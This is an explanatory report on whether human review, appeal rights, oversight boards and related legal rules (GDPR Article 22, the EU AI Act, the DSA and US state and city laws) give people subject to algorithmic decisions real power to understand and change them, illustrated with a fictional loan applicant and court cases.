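# How human review, appeal rights and oversight boards affect the agency of people subject to AI-mediated decisions

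## What agency means for a person judged by an algorithm, and three ways to protect it

Banks, employers, welfare offices, courts and social media companies use algorithms in deciding who gets credit, an interview, a benefit, bail or an account. Sometimes the algorithm decides alone, and sometimes it produces a score, ranking or recommendation that a member of staff considers before deciding. Both are AI-mediated decisions, and the person each decision is about is the decision subject.

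AI-mediated decisions are now common. The Icelandic bank Íslandsbanki answers online requests for overdrafts, credit cards, car loans and personal loans by automatically processing a credit assessment, according to its customer notice *Automated decision making*. In hiring, surveys of American human resources professionals show that the share of organisations using AI for such work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025 (cited in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*).

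Three designs are meant to give people some power over how algorithms judge them. Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, the organisation must involve a person in a decision before it takes effect. An appeal right lets the person judged ask for the decision to be reconsidered afterwards. An oversight board is a standing body, separate from day-to-day operations, that examines selected decisions or whole systems and rules or advises on them. Any of these might also make the system more accurate or its operators more comfortable, but those are different aims.

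### A refused loan

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) uses a fictional borrower named Kim in a survey experiment. Kim applies online for a loan to buy a house. The bank asks for Kim's income, credit score, date of birth, employment status, education, number of dependents and a few facts about the loan. A few hours later, the bank rejects the application by email.

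In the simplest version of the story, the algorithm alone decides Kim's application, and Kim can do nothing because the bank, citing time constraints, takes no objections. In another version, a bank employee acts as a human in the loop, checking an application when the algorithm's confidence in its prediction is low. Kim does not request this check or take part in it, and no check happens if the algorithm is wrong but its confidence is high.

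After the email, Kim can appeal in one of two ways. Kim can object and send further information, and the same system then reassesses the case, along with the same employee if there was one. Or Kim can ask for a different person to make a completely new decision, using only the information already on file.

Suppose Kim's bank had an oversight board that could pull files and examine the scoring model. The board might review Kim's refusal, or one like it, or no loan case at all for a year. If it found a fault in the model, it could tell the bank to change the rule for everybody. Whether Kim then got the money would depend on whether the ruling applied to past refusals and whether the house was still for sale.

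Something similar happened in Finland, with a public tribunal instead of a board. In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area who was trying to buy building materials online. He asked the company to justify its decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that in April 2018 the country's non-discrimination tribunal ordered the company to stop using the statistical method behind the refusal. The method scored people by gender, age, language and place of residence, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, and the company had not assessed the man's own finances. The tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and backed its order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. One man's complaint led to an order that also protected later applicants, but it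 came nearly three years after he was refused credit.

### Four measures of agency

For someone in Kim's position, agency is the ability to understand, influence and change the decision. Researchers can divide this ability into four parts and measure each one.

Information is whether the person knows that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them, and why the decision went as it did. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people do not always know they are subject to automated decisions. Voice is whether they can put their side to whoever decides. Effective control is whether something they do changes the outcome, which takes case records or a field experiment to find out. Perceived control is how much influence people say they have, which a questionnaire can measure quickly.

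The four do not rise and fall together. For example, a loan officer might telephone Kim, listen for twenty minutes and take notes, then uphold the refusal because bank policy forbids any departure from the score. Kim has had a voice and may feel influential, but never had any effective control.

In the opposite case, a reviewer notices an error in Kim's file and approves the loan before any refusal goes out. Kim is better off but has exercised no control, because nothing Kim did led to the change. Human review can greatly improve decision subjects' outcomes without increasing their agency, unless they have a way to present facts to the reviewer.

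The 267 respondents in the Kim experiment rated the process on a scale from −3 to 3. Without an appeal, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 on average and Kim's influence over the outcome at −1.69. The appeal with new information raised those averages to −0.81 and −1.21, and the appeal to a new judge raised them to −0.65 and −1.30. Both appeals improved the ratings for voice more than those for influence, but respondents still leaned towards saying that Kim had neither. They were reading about a fictional borrower, so their ratings are evidence only of how people perceive the process.

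Whether people feel heard may also depend on the outcome. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied group decisions rather than individual ones. One participant who had given an interview reported feeling heard, but said the feeling would not have lasted after a failure.

### Who acts, when, and with what power

The table compares the three main designs with two other safeguards, opt-outs and bias audits. An opt-out is the right to have a human decide from the start instead of an algorithm. A bias audit is an independent check of whether a system treats groups of people differently.

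| Design | Who acts | When | On which cases | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop requirement | A reviewer, usually on the organisation's staff | Before the decision takes effect | All of them, or those the system flags | To follow the algorithm's output or depart from it |
| Appeal right | The decision subject starts it, a reviewer decides | After the decision | Only those that people appeal | To reverse one decision |
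| Oversight board | A standing body outside daily operations | Mostly afterwards, sometimes years later | A selected few, or a whole system | To rule or advise, leaving the organisation to carry it out |
| Opt-out | The decision subject | Before the algorithm decides | Those of people who ask | To replace the algorithm with a human |
| Bias audit | An independent auditor | Before or during use | The system's results as a whole | To report on differences between groups |

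Wang and colleagues use the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to distinguish the two protections that individuals can use themselves, calling an appeal a form of voice and an opt-out a form of exit. An audit gives the individual no way to act, which makes it a good comparison. If people cared only about whether the system worked properly, an audit should satisfy them about as much as an appeal.

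The cells of such a table leave out a lot of variation, especially under "power". For example, Wang and colleagues described two kinds of human review to job seekers. In one, the AI makes a suggestion and a human decides. In the other, the AI screens applicants first and a human chooses among those who passed. An employer could describe either as keeping a human in the loop, but in the second the human never sees the applicants the AI rejects.

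Formal authority to override an algorithm does not by itself make a reviewer's oversight effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene, and calls it effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Reviewers who accept an output mainly because a machine produced it are showing automation bias, and some scholars call the resulting arrangement "quasi-automation". Between 2014 and 2019, for example, the Polish employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers could in principle override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

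Boards vary at least as much. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes Meta's Oversight Board as a chartered, court-like body that issues reasoned opinions and aims to set precedent. The external advisory group of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, was at the weak end of the range. Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

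### Contestability and recourse

A borrower who is refused a loan might want an explanation that helps them get the decision changed or get a better one next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the first aim contestability and the second recourse. Suppose a bank tells Kim that it would have approved the loan if Kim's income had been 5,000 dollars higher. This explanation offers recourse, because Kim can earn more and reapply. But it assumes that the refusal was right and gives Kim nothing with which to show that it was wrong.

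*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines a wrong decision by the bank's own standards. Let y be 1 if the borrower would repay and 0 if not. The bank wants its decision to equal y, and a decision that does is normatively correct. But the bank cannot know y in advance. It can only consider the probability p(x) that someone with features x would repay, and lend when p(x) exceeds some threshold τ. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct. In practice, the bank does not know the true probability and does not always have the true features, so it relies on a model's estimate computed from whatever is on file.

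Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is below 0.90. Kim's file lists a debt that Kim has already paid off, so the model returns 0.86 and the bank refuses the loan. Kim's true record warrants 0.93. The refusal therefore breaks the bank's own rule, and Kim can contest it on epistemic grounds by proving that the debt is paid. A second borrower's accurate record warrants 0.86, so the bank follows its rule when it refuses. Yet about 86 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid, and the bank refuses them all. Most of those refusals are normatively incorrect, but an appeal that only rechecks the file will not reveal an error.

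Freiesleben and colleagues think a decision should be reversed on any of three grounds. The first is incorrect data. The second is evidence that the model did not use and that would overturn the result, which is what the second borrower needs. The third is disagreement among models. If the data and theory support several models equally, and some would approve the loan, the bank has no good reason to rely on one that would reject it. Ordinary explanations of a model's behaviour seldom establish any of these grounds. For example, an explanation might imply that asking for a larger loan would have raised Kim's chances. That absurd result suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near Kim's case, but it does not show that the model is wrong about Kim.

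Information that helps someone challenge a decision may even be useless as advice. As Huang and Grote observe, the features that a decision-maker may not use, such as race, gender or age, tend to be ones that people cannot easily change. An applicant who is told "You would have been accepted if you were three years younger" cannot act on that, though it may be strong grounds for a complaint. A full set of such statements is also hard to produce, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features. For example, a model might reject an applicant who would still fail as a white person, or as a man, but who would pass as a white man. And the organisation that holds the evidence may not want to hand it over.

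Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision, and they use the lower standard in their definition of contestability. That seems fairer, given what a layperson can be expected to provide.

Some people object to the system itself rather than to their individual result. Before the main Kim experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest in a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision and their weights, and ten named the use of AI itself. Huang and Grote would classify most of these objections as questions of justification, meaning whether anyone should use the model on this population, and they place the burden of proof for that on developers and institutions. An individual appeal is poorly suited to such objections, but a board with authority over the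 whole system could at least hear them.

The term "recourse" is not used consistently, though. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) treat it as one form of contestability, alongside appeal and the design of systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their life cycle. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal holiday lets. The interviewees wanted help understanding a decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible, and a right of appeal alone does not meet those needs.

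### Three rates, and what studies measure instead of agency

Records of these safeguards usually give percentages with different denominators. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and its algorithm recommends refusing 400. Reviewers check all 1,000 recommendations and change 50 of the refusals to approvals, so the override rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The bank refuses the remaining 350 people. Of these, 35 appeal and 14 win, so the overturn rate is 14 in 35, or 40%. A board later issues ten rulings about the bank's lending and the bank carries out six, so the implementation rate is 60%.

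The reviewers changed the result for 50 people and the appeals for only 14, or 4% of everyone the bank refused, although at first glance the board did best and the reviewers worst. Nobody knows how many of the 315 people who never appealed would have won. The board's six rulings might concern only six borrowers, or they might rewrite a rule that affects thousands. A low override rate could mean that the algorithm is good or that reviewers approve its decisions without checking them. Of the three measures, the overturn rate comes closest to measuring effective control, because it counts cases where the decision subject acted and the outcome changed, but it should be reported with the share of people who appeal.

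Few studies measure agency directly. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on applicants and other decision subjects has mostly measured how fair people think a process is. Many of these older studies asked only for a single overall rating. Newer work such as *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also measures perceived fairness.

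Perceived fairness is worth studying, but it is a loose proxy for agency. When respondents in the Kim experiment explained in their own words what made the process fair or unfair, 47 of the 267 mentioned that leaving humans out could make it quick, and 44 discussed the merits and drawbacks of applying the same standard to everyone. A bank could decide quickly and apply the same standard to everyone, yet still give Kim no way to change the decision.

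## What the law gives the decision subject

In one version of Kim's story, an algorithm alone refuses the loan and the bank takes no objections. A bank in the EU could not lawfully do that. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, would give Kim three rights: to have a person look at the case, to present Kim's side of it and to contest the refusal. But if an employee studies the file before the bank refuses and plays a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply and Kim has none of those rights.

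Some rules on AI-mediated decisions give the decision subject a right to invoke, such as a right to an explanation or to a new decision by a human. Others only place a duty on the operator, such as training its reviewers or publishing an audit. A duty can protect people who never find out about the algorithm and so often cannot invoke a right. But when an operator neglects a duty, the decision subject can usually do little except complain to a regulator, which may not act.

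### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 applies only when three conditions are all met, as the Court of Justice of the EU explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). There must be a decision about a person; it must rest solely on automated processing, including profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances or performance at work; and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract is a legal effect, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what the rule covers, so a fully automated refusal of Kim's loan would qualify.

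Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards, and the Court held that these must include the same three rights. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

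These rights let Kim express a view and seek a new decision, but they do not guarantee effective control. The human reviewer acts for the bank and may have already worked on the case, and Article 22 sets no standard for when the reviewer must change the result. Under Article 12, the bank has a month to tell Kim what it has done about the request, or three months if the case is complex, and someone else may have bought the house by then.

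Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right that people had to claim. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court held that it is a prohibition in principle, so an operator can breach it even if nobody complains. That helps people who do not know that an algorithm was used to decide their case, though they must still act themselves to be heard.

### Two disputed credit scores

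A lender refused a loan to the woman whom the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU Court.

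SCHUFA's argument would have left her with no one to explain the score. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation of an automated decision because the lender had made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

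It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond such facts. In the previous section's worked example, reviewers changed 50 of the 400 refusals that the algorithm recommended, so a bad score still led to a refusal 87.5% of the time. Judges might disagree about whether such a score is decisive, and an applicant who wants to argue the point does not have the bank's figures.

The other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, the agency sued, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had not told CK enough. The agency had said little more than that it gave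 certain socio-demographic data equal weight. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, holding that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had sent her nothing new.

The agency's information also appeared to be false. It showed CK as having very good credit, which hardly fits with a refusal over 10 euros a month. A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. This included her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

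The EU Court held that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, mainly so that they can state their view and contest the result. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. The operator must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can follow. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

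The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation is more useful for recourse than for challenging the decision, but the right of access also covers the personal data on file, so CK could check those data for errors. Rijo notes that an operator claiming trade secrecy must submit its claim to the authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer.

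Both women won on the law, but each waited more than five years for a ruling from the EU Court, OQ after her complaint and CK after her earlier victory in 2019. Such rulings establish what people may demand, but they are poor evidence of what happens to the many who ask once, receive a vague letter and give up.

### When a human counts

Because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, operators could try to avoid it by putting a person near the end of the process. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which, Rijo reports, require human involvement to be meaningful. Article 22 still applies if a reviewer approves every score. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

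California's privacy regulator has written the most precise test for human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

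An employee at Kim's bank who reviews 200 files a day and sees only a score and a "confirm" button would fail the Californian test because they have no other information to analyse. They would probably count as a token reviewer in the EU too. A colleague who reads whole files, understands the model's weaknesses and sometimes approves loans against the model's recommendation would pass both tests.

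With the more careful reviewer, Kim has a better chance of a correct decision but loses the right under Article 22 to speak to that reviewer or contest the result. Lawmakers wrote Article 22 to guard against decisions made without humans, and it treats a conscientious reviewer as a substitute for the decision subject's participation. Other laws, such as those on discrimination or consumer credit, may still help Kim.

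Outsiders have difficulty applying these tests. Whether a review was meaningful depends on how long the reviewer spent, what was on the screen and whether managers tolerated disagreement, which some managers in the Polish employment service did not. The operator holds this evidence, while the decision subject sees only a letter. Operators have to explain a system's logic "at least" in Article 22 cases, so an operator that considers its human review meaningful may conclude that the article doesn't apply and that it owes no explanation. The person then has to prove that the review was not meaningful without access to the evidence. Regulators can demand the records, and they sometimes act on Article 22, as Uber's fine of 825 million euros shows.

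### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have changed Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions to a list of conditions under which operators may make them. It would also have settled a dispute over the exception for contracts. On a strict reading of that exception, a bank cannot call automated loan decisions "necessary" if its staff could make them. Under the proposal, automated decisions could have counted as necessary even if a human could make them.

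The digital rights network EDRi (2026) argued that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The change to the contract exception seems the more important of the two. Kim would still have the right to contest an automated refusal, but could no longer argue that the bank should not have automated the decision.

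The drafts from the Council, which represents the member states, partly reverse the Commission's changes. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. A later draft dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right. But its recital 38 keeps the Commission's point about contracts, which allows an operator to automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. The recital adds that an operator with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

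Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks could not start because the European Parliament had not settled its own position and was dealing with more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In June, a joint draft by two parliamentary committees had largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains the law until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

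The same package could make it harder to find out about an automated decision. The Council's May draft would let operators refuse or charge for an access request if they can show that the requester has an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. The Commission's version went further, and EDRi objected that it would let operators refuse requests that did not relate exclusively to data protection. Turki (2026) recalls in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

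### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight, but decision subjects cannot invoke it. It requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover how the reviewer works with the system, and Article 14 gives decision subjects no right to meet the reviewer or know who it was.

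Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is not limited to solely automated decisions, so an organisation cannot avoid this duty by adding a human reviewer. However, Article 86 includes no right to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such an explanation.

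Under Article 6 of the Act, a system on the high-risk list can also fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and most scoring of applicants and borrowers is profiling.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to simplify the rules have postponed it. Parliament approved them in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

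Article 86 has arguably applied since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is inside that chapter, so a rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 today could expect a dispute about whether it binds anyone yet.

### Platforms' users and workers

The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, protects users of social media and other online platforms according to what the platform did to them, largely regardless of whether a human or an algorithm did it. If a platform suspends a trader's account, for example, Article 17 requires it to give the trader specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule or law it applied, and whether it used automated means.

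Article 20 then gives the trader at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which is a looser requirement than making them. Article 21 also lets the trader take the dispute to any certified dispute settlement body. The body normally has 90 days to reach a result and charges the trader little or nothing, but it cannot impose a binding decision on the platform. Small platforms are exempt from both articles.

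These articles are more useful to decision subjects than Article 22 because they combine reasons for the decision, an internal appeal and an outside review. A platform can't avoid these duties by adding a nominal human to the original decision. Their obvious weakness is that the platform can decline to follow the outside body's decision, leaving the trader to go to court.

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps, including many who are self-employed. It covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so it still applies when a human signs off on the system's output. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, and the company must send a substantiated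 written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation.

The law is therefore unusual in combining human involvement before the decision, an explanation and an appeal. As a directive, however, it takes effect through national legislation, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. A driver in a country that missed the deadline may have little law to rely on against a private company for now.

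### Britain's safeguards without a general ban

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22, which it had inherited from the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Rijo describes the change as a move away from the EU's default. An operator in the UK may now fully automate significant decisions without needing a contract, a law or the person's consent, provided it supplies safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

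The safeguards in Article 22C let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Kim could therefore demand nearly the same things in London as in Paris. But in London Kim has lost the prohibition, which protected people whether or not they demanded anything.

The British text also defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling (Article 22A, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), so a reviewer who mostly passes on the result of profiling is less likely to count as meaningfully involved. But Article 22D lets ministers set out in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could widen or narrow the safeguards without a new act of Parliament.

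### American states and New York City

California's rules on automated decision-making technology bind businesses from 1 January 2027 and apply to significant decisions about matters such as housing, education, work and healthcare. For example, a landlord who is covered by the rules and screens rental applications with software must tell applicants about the software beforehand. Applicants can ask afterwards how it worked and how the landlord used its output.

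The tenant can also opt out, unless the landlord offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The business therefore chooses whether people get what Hirschman calls exit (opting out) or voice (appealing), and the tenant might not get both. Some job applicants may get neither, because an employer can refuse opt-outs if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

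On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, a separate law on automated systems at work. Its central rule bars employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker. As with Article 22, the effect of this human-in-the-loop requirement will depend largely on how much a manager must do to count as having made the decision.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. People who receive an unfavourable decision can learn what part the technology played, correct factual errors in their data and ask for human review, though the operator must provide that review only where commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general must write detailed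 rules, which will affect how much this limit weakens the right to human review.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies mainly on bias audits. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. A candidate who is worried by an audit's results can withdraw or complain to the city.

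Employers can also avoid Local Law 144 by changing how much weight they give a tool's score. The law applies only if the employer uses nothing but the score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A tool is covered if its score counts for 40% of the decision and two interviews count for 30% each. If the employer weights all three equally, the tool is no longer covered, although a low score hurts the candidate almost as much as before.

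### Who may invoke what

The table sets the rules side by side. It leaves out general rights to complain to a regulator or sue.

| Rule | What brings a decision within it | What the decision subject may invoke | What the operator must do unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Explanation, human intervention, a hearing, a challenge | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies |
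| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for hiring and credit) | Use of a high-risk system | Nothing | Build the system so that humans can oversee it |
| AI Act, Article 86 (start date arguable) | A significant decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output | Explanation | Nothing further |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | A platform's restriction of content or an account | Internal complaint, outside dispute settlement | Give reasons and disclose automation |
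| Platform Work Directive (through national law) | A decision that a system takes or supports | Explanation, a contact person, review within two weeks | Have a human decide on suspensions and terminations |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Representations, human intervention, a challenge | Tell people about the decision |
| California's automated decision rules (from January 2027) | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human | Explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Give notice before use |
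| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal at work | Mainly the ban itself | Not rely solely on an automated system |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Technology that materially influences an important decision | Correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable | Give notice, and explain unfavourable decisions |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A hiring score that outweighs other criteria | A request for another process, which the employer may refuse | Commission and publish a yearly bias audit |

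None of these rules gives an individual the right to bring a case before a standing oversight board. The nearest equivalent is a dispute settlement body under the Digital Services Act, which hears individual disputes and has no authority over the system that produced them. Regulators can examine whole systems, but they set their own priorities.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. Each year, the participating authorities examine the same issue in their own countries and then compare their findings. Recruitment is a sensible choice because rejected applicants rarely know whether a person read their application. An authority can ask the employer how many applications its reviewers saw, how long they spent on each and how often they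 disagreed with the software.

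## Why each design might protect agency, and why it might fail

EU law lets Kim contest an automated refusal but doesn't explain what this right is for. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, found no explanation in the preambles of the GDPR or the AI Act. Theories of justice offer two kinds of reason for allowing a challenge. It may correct an error, or it may be valuable in itself, whatever the result, because it treats the person with respect. If only correcting errors matters, a good enough reviewer could make Kim's appeal unnecessary, but if respect matters too, greater accuracy can't fully replace the appeal.

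### Control or standing

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine a conflict and several ways of settling it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that a strong majority thought it fairest for advocates to argue each side before a third party who then decided. Thibaut and Walker explained such preferences by how much decision control and process control the disputants have. Decision control is their power to shape the outcome directly, and process control is their influence over the evidence and arguments. Disputants who bargain with each other keep both. In an ideal adversarial trial, they keep only process control. They have neither when an inquisitor gathers the evidence and then rules.

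A reviewer who studies Kim's file without contacting Kim is in the inquisitor's position. An appeal that allows new information gives Kim some control over the process, though the bank still decides. On Thibaut and Walker's instrumental account, Kim should want that control because it improves the chance of a good outcome.

According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they recommended adversarial trials only for legal disputes, where the aim is justice, and wanted inquisitors to settle scientific disputes, where the aim is truth. But Sevier's experiments suggest that the public sees some legal disputes, such as who committed a murder, as mainly about truth, and associates inquisitorial procedures with accuracy. So Kim might be content to let an investigator establish whether a debt was paid, but want to argue in person about whether six months of illness should count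 against a borrower.

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler put more weight on standing. They argue that people care about being heard and treated with dignity partly because they infer from it how an authority regards them. This helps explain a case MacCoun describes. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced informal arbitration for car accident claims of up to 15,000 dollars, hoping to relieve its courts. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% as more people went to a hearing, and cases took longer. In surveys, litigants most often said they wanted to "tell my side of the story", and they rated this above winning or saving money.

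Surveys like these can't rule out that people are being gracious about losing. But other research, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that giving people a chance to speak makes a procedure seem fairer to them even when they speak too late to change the decision. That is hard to explain if people want a hearing only for the control it gives them.

If people value appeals for correcting mistakes, they should value them more when an algorithm makes more mistakes, but if they value appeals for the respect they convey, the error rate should make little difference. Wang and colleagues tested this in an experiment with job seekers. They expected the appeal to give the clearest test because a rejected applicant can use it directly to get a second look. A bias audit is a weaker test because it examines how errors are distributed across groups, not how many there are. Human involvement is hard to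 interpret because it might offer both correction and respect.

If people care as much about how an authority treats them as the relational account says, the authority can exploit them by treating them well and giving them nothing. MacCoun calls this the double-edged sword of procedural fairness. A bank could make a policy of hearing people out, as the loan officer did with Kim, and then upholding every refusal. Even if Lind and Tyler are right about what people value, the fact that people feel respected by an organisation is poor evidence that it has given them agency.

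### Power that has to answer to people

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that freedom means non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in their choices at will, without having to consider their interests, even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master is still unfree. By the same reasoning, a bank with a very accurate algorithm and polite staff could still dominate Kim if nobody could make the bank answer for a refusal.

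A human-in-the-loop requirement does little against domination because the reviewer works for the bank. The bank has as much power over Kim as before, though a person now exercises more of it. An appeal protects Kim better if the bank must give reasons and someone independent can overrule it. A board needs similar powers, and borrowers need a way to get its attention.

Abiri makes a related argument about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept power as rightful. Even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who get no reasons and no review. Private companies can provide both, and may be less arbitrary if they do. But Abiri thinks an appeals process or a court-like board can justify only how a company uses its power over public speech, not why it should have that power. On this view, Meta's Oversight Board could rule well in every case and still not justify Meta having that power. Abiri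 wants institutions that the public already recognises to help set the rules, and reviewers to correct faulty rules as well as individual results.

People can also escape power by leaving. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how customers and members go elsewhere or complain when an organisation gets worse. Leaving only helps if there is an alternative. Kim can apply to another bank, but will face the same bad score if both banks buy scores from the same agency. Someone claiming welfare has no second welfare office to try. An opt-out helps here because it lets people avoid the algorithm while still dealing with the organisation.

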